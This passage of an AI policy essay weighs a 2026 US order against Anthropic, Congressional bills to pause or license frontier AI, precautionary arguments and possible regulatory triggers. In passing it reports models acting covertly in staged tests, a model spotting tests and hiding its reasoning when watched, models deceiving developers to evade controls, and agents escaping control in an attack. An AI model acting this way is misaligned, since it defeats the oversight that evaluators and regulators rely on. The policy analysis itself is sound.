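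Under the rule for comparing the two errors, whether the order was right depends heavily on what officials knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown cost $500 million and would have prevented an attack costing $50 billion. The shutdown was then worthwhile if the attack had more than about a 1 per cent chance of happening. Two people could reason correctly from different evidence and disagree about whether it did. Someone who has seen only the public evidence might put the probability at 0.1 per cent and call the order a mistake, while an official who has seen a frightening classified result might put it at 5 per cent and call the order obviously right.

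Later events cannot settle the matter either. Even if the probability of an attack without the order was 5 per cent, there would have been no attack 19 times out of 20. The return of Fable 5 in July does not show that the danger was imaginary, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then. The company says that researchers at the department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If they did judge the old ones that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but the public has only Anthropic's word for it.

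Officials can reasonably reply that publishing a way past a model's safeguards shows attackers how to use it, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. A report on a test against classified networks could reveal where those networks are weak. If the government could never act on evidence that is unsafe to publish, it would have to ignore some of its most direct evidence of danger. A strict version of premise 2, in which every citizen must be able to check the evidence, would therefore rule out some security measures.

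Premise 2 requires only that others, not necessarily the general public, can check the evidence. American judges already read classified material in private in some cases, and members of the congressional intelligence committees receive secret briefings. A second agency with its own experts could repeat a test. The company can usually see the evidence too, since it knows its product's weaknesses better than anyone and may be able to fix them. Due process, the principle that people should know the case against them and have a chance to answer it, requires at least this access. Anthropic had only hours to answer a letter that gave few details, and BIS did not have to consult another department.

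Secrecy is also a much weaker reason for withholding the standard than for withholding the evidence. The government could keep its test classified and still announce that it will restrict any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack without help once its safeguards are bypassed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control once it has identified the technical features that concern it, so that all developers would know what to expect. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, taking into account how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon findings would score low on the first factor. Companies should not have the final say over such a scale, because they would have a reason to set the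 bar for government action too high.

If the government publishes a standard, developers may train a model to stay just below its threshold, or attackers may learn which abilities officials are not watching. The government could reduce these risks by keeping the test questions secret and reserving an emergency power for dangers the standard missed. Conner recommends that Congress give the president such a power temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. He also accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. If the emergency power had a time limit and required review by a judge who could read the classified evidence, the government could still have issued the order on the evening of 12 June, but it would soon have had to justify it to someone outside the administration.

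## Bills in Congress that would halt or license development

The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, too short to show what harm a long halt would do. Congress now has several bills that would let officials stop AI development for longer, and one that would permanently outlaw part of it. That bill is the hardest test of premise 5, the claim that coercion itself does grave and sometimes irreversible harm. The bill's supporters answer that no government action to prevent extinction could be as irreversible as extinction.

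### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department could regulate it, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already exceeded 10^25 in 2023. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt with extra training) such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. People could keep using models already released,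 but unless the law made an exception, developers could not retrain those models to fix safety faults.

The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The bill combines a temporary halt, a permanent licensing system for most advanced AI, and a criminal ban on the most powerful kind.

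The ban depends on a definition that the sponsors have already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the finished bill, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The newer wording is narrower, since a model that only equals skilled people at many tasks would no longer qualify.

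Nobody can measure what a system can do before it is trained, so a ban on developing superintelligence has to rely on extrapolated estimates of what a training run will produce. The bill partly avoids this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

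Officials can test existing systems for such characteristics, but the list may already cover models on the market. Several models acted covertly in Apollo's staged tests, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers. Depending on how the department interprets "deceive", the ban on precursors could be much broader than the ban on superintelligence.

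People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the law could bar others from the AI industry for 10 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognise than a system that exceeds human abilities in most domains. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A prosecutor would probably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk existed when training began, and the defence could cite premise 3, that nobody can check estimates of such risks.

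The sponsors rely partly on events that others can check. Their press release cites AI models that bypassed restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated research into better AI. These events may justify restrictions on hacking tools or virus design. Justifying the permanent ban also requires showing that AI could lead to human extinction, for which the evidence is weakest.

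Some people in the industry accept that step. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the danger seriously, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the bill and asked for a more measured approach.

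### Three bills that would let officials block a model

Three other proposals would allow development to continue but let the government stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

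All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have someone evaluate advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests a model and what must happen before officials can block it.

| Bill | Who examines the model | Who may block it | On what ground | When the power applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Department of AI | Department of AI | During the pause, the amount of computing alone; afterwards, lack of approval | At once, before training |
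| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Commerce Department | The developer has no approval | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Commerce Department | In the July version, an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Once officials find such a risk |

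The legal standard for blocking a model largely determines who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the developer has approval, so the developer would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the administration's current approach, the de facto licensing that followed the June order. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development only if a company's actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on the government, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 would hardly count as imminent. This bill comes closest to premise 1, but it would still allow officials to act before any harm occurs.

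The SAFE AI Act is in between. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and government evaluators would test them before a company used them, even internally. The Hugging Face attack shows why internal use matters, since it came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

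Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of its measures would not begin until September 2028. The emergency orders partly fill that gap, but officials would have to issue them before the draft's standards and tests were working, so they would be using its most severe power when they had the least evidence.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, takes the opposite approach to inconclusive evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but a dangerous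 model could reach the public because officials were short of staff.

### The voluntary accord and the bills' prospects

President Trump opposes this kind of law. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

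*United States*, Tam's legal overview, lists the accord among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by 31 December. If the companies comply, the accord will produce some of the evidence that premise 2 requires, and much sooner than a new law could. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can ignore them without breaking any law. Casar objects that no other industry is allowed to regulate itself by its own tolerance for risk.

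By early December 2026 none of the bills had become law. The Senate version of the Ban Act was with the Commerce Committee and the House version with the Oversight Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the original FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so of the three, only the SAFE AI Act, with Maloy's support, has a Republican sponsor. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

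The Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto by Trump takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A ban on superintelligence is therefore unlikely to become law before the next presidential election, though a milder bill with Republican support has a better chance.

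### Irreversible harm and the worst case

The argument for acting before harm occurs rests on the difference between correctable and irreversible mistakes. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the other choice open has value in itself. A simple expected-value comparison between acting now and never acting omits that value.

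In a hypothetical case, a system has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Building it gains 100 units if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, and waiting a year loses 5. Building at once is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than never building. If the developer waits, learns whether the system is dangerous and builds only if it is safe, waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90. If the developer learns nothing and builds anyway, waiting is worth only 40. With these numbers, and assuming no false alarms, the pause is worthwhile if it gives the developer more than a 10 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous system.

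This is a good argument for a pause during which people learn something, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, which has no value in the example. It also raises a difficulty for the Ban Act, which would forbid training or modifying any system above its threshold. Much of what researchers know about dangerous behaviour comes from doing both to capable models. Under the bill, they could still study released models, but they could not test whether a new training method made a large model safer.

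The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers an argument that does not need the 5 per cent. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, the maximin rule that Tokson recommends for AI. Gardiner limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
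2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition. People who dismiss the published extinction estimates as worthless have also granted the first, so premise 3 helps the precautionary view. A sceptic who wants to block Gardiner's argument on the first condition has to claim that the probability is known to be low, which requires the kind of estimate that premise 3 rules out.

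The sceptic can more easily dispute the other two conditions. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about gains above the present minimum. Gardiner also needs a way to separate realistic threats from fantasies without relying on probabilities, and evidence about how the harm would happen could provide one. The Hugging Face attack made it realistic that agents might escape their developer's control for several days, but it is much weaker evidence that escaped agents could kill everyone.

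Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, claims that overregulating AI would do far less harm than underregulating it. If she is right, a government that is unsure should lean towards regulation, just as a small chance of a fire justifies buying insurance. The claim is plausible for audits and short halts, because a later Congress can repeal a bad rule and most of the products it blocks will only be delayed. It is much less plausible for a permanent ban. If advanced AI would have been safe and would have cured most diseases, the ban would deprive every later generation of those cures, a loss with no obvious upper limit.

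Grace's comparison also covers how much harm each error does but not how often each occurs, and nobody knows their relative frequency for AI. If underregulation does 100 times as much harm as overregulation, but governments would overregulate 200 times for every catastrophe they prevented, leaning towards regulation would do more harm than good.

### Whether precaution forbids the precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A country that bans nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. If the principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm, it forbids both building nuclear plants and banning them. Sunstein says people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

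The philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He showed that versions of the principle share a structure, in which the government should apply a certain remedy if there is a certain amount of evidence that an activity might cause a certain kind of damage. Some versions require the remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible. Manson replied that someone can always describe a way the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. He compared the problem to Pascal's wager, in which a person who bets on one god might be punished for it by a different god.

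Critics of an AI halt can easily describe such paths. For example, a halt could leave a dictatorship with the most powerful AI. If possibility alone is enough, the principle would forbid both halting AI development and continuing it.

Gardiner's fourth condition meets Manson's objection because it excludes outcomes that are only possible. Sunstein himself proposes a narrower precautionary principle for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that the government also considers the costs of precaution. The two objections therefore defeat the common argument that a halt must be right because extinction is possible, but they don't defeat every form of the precautionary view.

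Gardiner's rule then requires comparing only the realistic worst cases. It supports a halt if the realistic worst case of continuing is extinction and that of halting is only slower growth and later medicines. But like Tokson's version, it doesn't settle what to do if another country would build the same dangerous system anyway. The argument for a national pause therefore also needs an account of what other countries would do.

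### Enforcing a pause across the world

Sanders and Casar accept that action by one country is not enough. Their bill would have the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to hold back countries that try to build it. Casar says some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause before such an agreement exists. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei has an interest in continuing development, but the problem he describes exists regardless of that interest.

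Two other critics, Nora Belrose in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and Matthew Barnett in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), warned that enforcing an effective global pause could lead to tyranny. Barnett stressed that a pause would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, an ability that requires a huge data centre today may later require much less computing power.

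A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to reach the Ban Act's threshold of 10^25. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^25 calculations today will take about 10^22 in ten years. One chip could then finish the training in about four months. Inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a few chips, rather than the limited number of very large buildings they have to watch today.

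The Ban Act would let the new department adjust its threshold every year, so the law could follow this trend. But each time the department lowered the threshold, more people would be subject to a law with 20-year prison terms. A worldwide version would need inspectors with similar powers in every country, and an authority that could punish governments that refused to admit them. That authority could easily use the same powers against its opponents.

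The fear applies mainly to pauses that last for decades, so the objection is much stronger against the permanent ban than against the temporary pause. During a pause of a year or two, the most powerful training runs would still require large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can inspect factories and data centres without reading anyone's messages, much as they inspect nuclear plants.

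Supporters of the ban can also argue that superintelligence might create a tyranny by giving whoever controls it an advantage no opposition could overcome. Their definition of superintelligence mentions overthrowing the government partly for this reason. Police states usually depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, but a ruler with very capable AI might no longer need them. Enforcing the ban and allowing superintelligence therefore both risk tyranny, and it is hard to say which risk is larger. A treaty that limited inspections to large computing sites and expired after a few years would reduce the danger from enforcement, but it would postpone the question of what to do once small sites become powerful enough.

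### Deaths from delayed medicine

Premise 5 is most persuasive when it concerns people who are already ill. Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious topic, examined the harm that waiting could do in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence, and it might cure ageing.

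In one of his calculations, the average person has about 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Building it would then lengthen the average person's expected life even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI medicine added only five years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 11 per cent, and if it added one year, about 2.4 per cent.

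The calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it is more relevant to the Ban Act's permanent ban than to a pause. The lives lost to a pause are those of people who die while it lasts. Roughly 62 million people die each year, about 0.75 per cent of the 8.3 billion now alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them and given them very long lives, a one-year pause would save as many expected years of life as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

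That is around a quarter of the 3 per cent median that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, so an expert who thought a year of safety research could remove a quarter of the risk should support the pause. It is also about twice the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, so on their figure no one-year pause could do more good than harm for people now alive.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had counted everyone who might live in the future and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A reader who cares about future people will probably settle between these positions, but counting everyone who might live brings back the limitless stakes that can justify almost any measure. A government would also have difficulty telling a dying patient to wait for the sake of people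 who may never exist.

Under many of the newer paper's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the system they are worried about. Rules that block a finished model, as the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would, fit this plan better than the Ban Act, which would stop training before researchers had a system to study. But the plan works only if the finished system cannot do harm inside the company, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that.

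The pause would also do less harm than the paper's figures suggest if weaker AI provided much of the medical benefit. Casar says his bill would not stop all AI systems, and he expects the technology to help medicine. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed far less computing than the bill's threshold. Researchers could keep building such tools, and doctors could keep using general models already on the market. The loss would be the discoveries that only larger new models could have made, which nobody can measure in advance.

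Some defenders of a pause reply that withholding a benefit is not a harm. On this view, a patient who dies for lack of a drug that nobody has invented is killed by her disease, not by the government. That is reasonable if the government only declines to fund the research, but a ban also stops other people from helping her. Someone who forbids a bystander to throw a rope to a drowning man shares responsibility for his death.

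But if throwing the rope might drag the whole crowd into the water, the bystander has no clear right to attempt the rescue without the crowd's consent, and a police officer may be justified in stopping him. The deaths from delay still count against the officer's decision, even if they are called a withheld benefit. Most governments already accept some deaths from delay when they require companies to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it. They do not usually forbid the laboratory work, however, so this precedent supports approval before release more than a ban on development.

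### Whether a pause can be reversed

Supporters of a pause often point out that Congress can lift an unnecessary pause, but nobody can undo extinction. This is the central difference between the two errors, and premise 5 does not remove it. Deaths during a pause are also permanent, but humanity would survive them and could change course.

Ending a pause may nevertheless be harder than starting one. Officials take the blame if they allow a disaster, but few voters will know if a pause delayed a medicine. Research groups that break up during a pause also won't re-form as soon as the law expires. Belrose warned that if companies keep buying better chips during a pause on training, they can make a sudden jump when it ends, giving society less time to adapt than steady progress would have. A law could prevent this by also limiting new computing capacity, but that would be a larger and more expensive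 intervention.

The way the Ban Act ends its pause makes these problems worse. A president who disliked both the pause and the new department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty. Officials who feared making a mistake could delay the department's safety rules for years. The pause would continue in either case without anyone having to show that advanced AI was still dangerous.

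Amodei proposes a much shorter wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed period has the opposite weakness, because it may end before the safety work is finished. Congress could combine the two by setting an expiry date and allowing an extension only if the department published its reasons and both chambers approved. The government would then have to make its case again at regular intervals, and the halt would end by default if officials had found no new reason to continue it.

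## Which observable events could serve as the trigger

The Ban Act's pause would begin when the law took effect, regardless of what AI models were doing. Most other laws and bills use an event as the trigger, such as a model exceeding a size limit, scoring too high on a test of dangerous abilities or hurting someone. Premise 4, that harm will become visible in time to act, depends on how much warning actual harm gives. The premise is easier to judge when actual harm is compared with other triggers, because a trigger that gives little warning may still be better than one that nobody can observe.

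### What a trigger has to specify

A complete trigger specifies the quantity to measure, the value at which the trigger takes effect, who measures it, the coercive action that follows, and the condition that ends that action. If a law omits one of these, someone gains discretion. A developer that measures its own systems can choose a lenient method, and officials can prolong a restriction indefinitely if the law sets no condition for ending it.

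| Case | Quantity and value | Who measures | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene rule (1987) | More than 1 ppm in workplace air | Employers | Duty to reduce exposure | Exposure falls below the limit |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations in training | Developer, then the European Commission | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk |
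| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations in training | Developer | Safety duties and incident reports | No end date |
| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | Ability to replace rare weapons specialists | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic decides |
| Order against Anthropic (June 2026) | Not published | Commerce Department | Licence for foreign users | The Commerce Secretary withdraws it |

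Only the benzene rule uses a number that outsiders can check and whose relation to harm researchers had studied by counting cases. The EU and California use exact numbers that are only loosely related to danger. Anthropic's threshold is more closely related to danger but has no number, and the June order had no public standard.

The next table gives a rough judgement of the five main kinds of trigger.

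| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Lead time | Room for manipulation | Link to the feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Long | Moderate | Weak |
| Evaluation result | Yes, if they can rerun the test | Moderate | Large if the developer runs the test | Moderate, for the first steps |
| Near miss | Often only the developer can | Uncertain | Large, through concealment | Strong, for part of the path |
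| Realised harm | Usually, though the cause may be unclear | Depends on how fast harm grows | Moderate | Strong for similar harm, weak for extinction |
| Estimated expected harm | No | Long | Very large | Direct, if the estimate is right |

### Training compute and the EU's powers

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. The developer has to plan it in advance and training takes time, so a rule can take effect before a large model exists. Inspectors can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^25 calculations.

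The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. To rebut the presumption, the developer has to argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, so it bears part of the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable.

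A developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but must test it, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

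The Commission can require a recall before harm occurs, so the EU has rejected a strict observed-harm rule. But the Commission's powers concern models on the European market, and they are poorly suited to an unreleased model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Training compute measures a developer's effort better than it measures danger, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. And since GPT-4 probably passed 10^25 operations in 2023, a trigger set at that level now applies to ordinary commercial products. A compute trigger is a sensible way to decide who must register and run tests, but it doesn't show when a halt is due.

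### Evaluation results

Evaluations measure abilities more directly, and officials can use them before a model's release. But a trigger based on evaluations must specify more than a percentage. Suppose a law restricts any model that succeeds in more than 30 per cent of simulated computer attacks. If a model's true success rate is 30 per cent, chance will typically move its score by 4 or 5 points in a test of 100 runs. A developer that took the test 20 times and submitted the lowest score would report about 21 per cent on average. With 10,000 runs per test, doing this would lower the reported score by less than one point on average.

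Running a test more times does not help if its conditions are unrepresentative. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that people were reading it.

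According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A legal trigger would have to specify in advance what happens after an inconclusive result. If the law blocks release, the developer bears the burden of proof, which under premise 1 belongs to the government. If the law allows release, a developer benefits from making its tests inconclusive. Requiring a second test by someone else seems better than either option, as long as the law limits how long the developer must wait.

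Companies already use their own evaluation triggers. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* adds that companies moved their thresholds as competition grew. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

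### Near misses and the legal definition of an incident

Events outside the laboratory could also trigger regulation. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the rules that determine when someone must report an AI incident to a higher authority. They found that, as of April 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 in most cases required a report only after harm had occurred.

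The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The main exception to this harm requirement is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to produce the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

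The trouble with waiting for harm is that different people see different parts of the same event. A developer may know that someone stole its model but never learn what the thieves did with it, while doctors or police may see the damage and have no idea where it began. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when three conditions hold together:

1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action.
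3. Nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Their precedent comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules oblige countries to report a single case of smallpox.

If the first condition holds, premise 4 fails, at least for a government that does not act quickly. The requirement of high probability is harder to meet. Most people would not call the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent high, though both are estimates of the worst possible harm. But in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, and an official who agreed with him would consider the requirement met. Officials applying the rule would therefore still face the dispute over extrapolated estimates. That dispute matters less here than it would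 for a halt, since the rule only requires somebody to make a report. The rule is easier to apply to smallpox than to AI, because doctors know from millions of past infections what one case can lead to.

Gomez and colleagues list events that would always require escalation, so that regulators don't have to estimate a probability each time: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. Their framework also has a category for near misses, such as when security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which a criminal could have used to do far more damage.

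They tried their framework on ten incidents. Five reached the highest level, two produced an alert and three required no international response. This is a useful demonstration but a weak test, because the same researchers designed the criteria and classified the incidents. They accept that other assessors might have classified some incidents differently.

No binding AI framework required near-miss reports at the time of the study. In aviation, international rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle, because people who expect punishment are less likely to talk. A near-miss trigger for AI faces the same problem. If any report could lead to a year-long halt, staff would have a strong reason to call the event a minor fault. A short halt for investigation, with heavier penalties for concealment than for the event itself, would give them less reason to hide it.

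### Realised harm and the attack on a British ministry

A trigger based on realised harm seems the most objective, since officials can count deaths and add up repair bills, but it can miss harm spread across many incidents. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, applies to each incident separately. A thousand attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without reaching it. EU rules address this problem by requiring financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

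Some harms don't occur as separate incidents that can be combined. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest that an abnormal rise in the rate should be the trigger for such harms, much as banks investigate when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. This is a good idea, but it requires a baseline, because the figure of 500,000 does not show how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT.

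Attributing harm to AI can be hard even after a single, obvious event. On 26 November 2026, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported two days later that the department had confirmed the attack was deliberate. The department took its online services offline as a precaution, and they were still unavailable on 1 December. Payments continued, and officials said they had no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

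Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Downing Street's statement was more cautious. Nobody has said publicly whether AI agents carried out the attack or only helped human hackers. The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

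According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the government has not identified the AI tools, and its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Even if the damage had passed $1 billion, officials would not have known which developer to restrict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no new abilities, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the same is true of the November attack, repairing government computers might do more to prevent another than halting the training of new models.

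### Estimated expected harm

In principle, the best trigger would be expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its size. Aviation comes close to this. Levy and Perl report that the probability of failure for a safety-critical function such as flight control must not exceed one in a billion per hour, whereas no major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose that officials first choose an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and that engineers then use statistical tests to check whether a system stays below it. This sensibly separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it.

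The method covers accidental errors, and its worked example is an automatic braking system. It does not cover malicious attacks, which are among the main dangers of frontier models. Very low probabilities are also hard to confirm by testing alone. Even with no failures, it would take about three billion hours of testing to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. With 20,000 copies running day and night, that would take 17 years. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how each function could fail.

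Nuclear engineers do something similar with fault trees, which show how combinations of broken parts and human errors could lead to an accident. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works less well for AI because the method assumes engineers can list most failures in advance, while a general-purpose model can do almost anything a user asks, in settings that nobody planned. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the term covers. Until there is one, officials could justify almost any decision by choosing a risk model that supports it.

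### How long a government has after the first large harm

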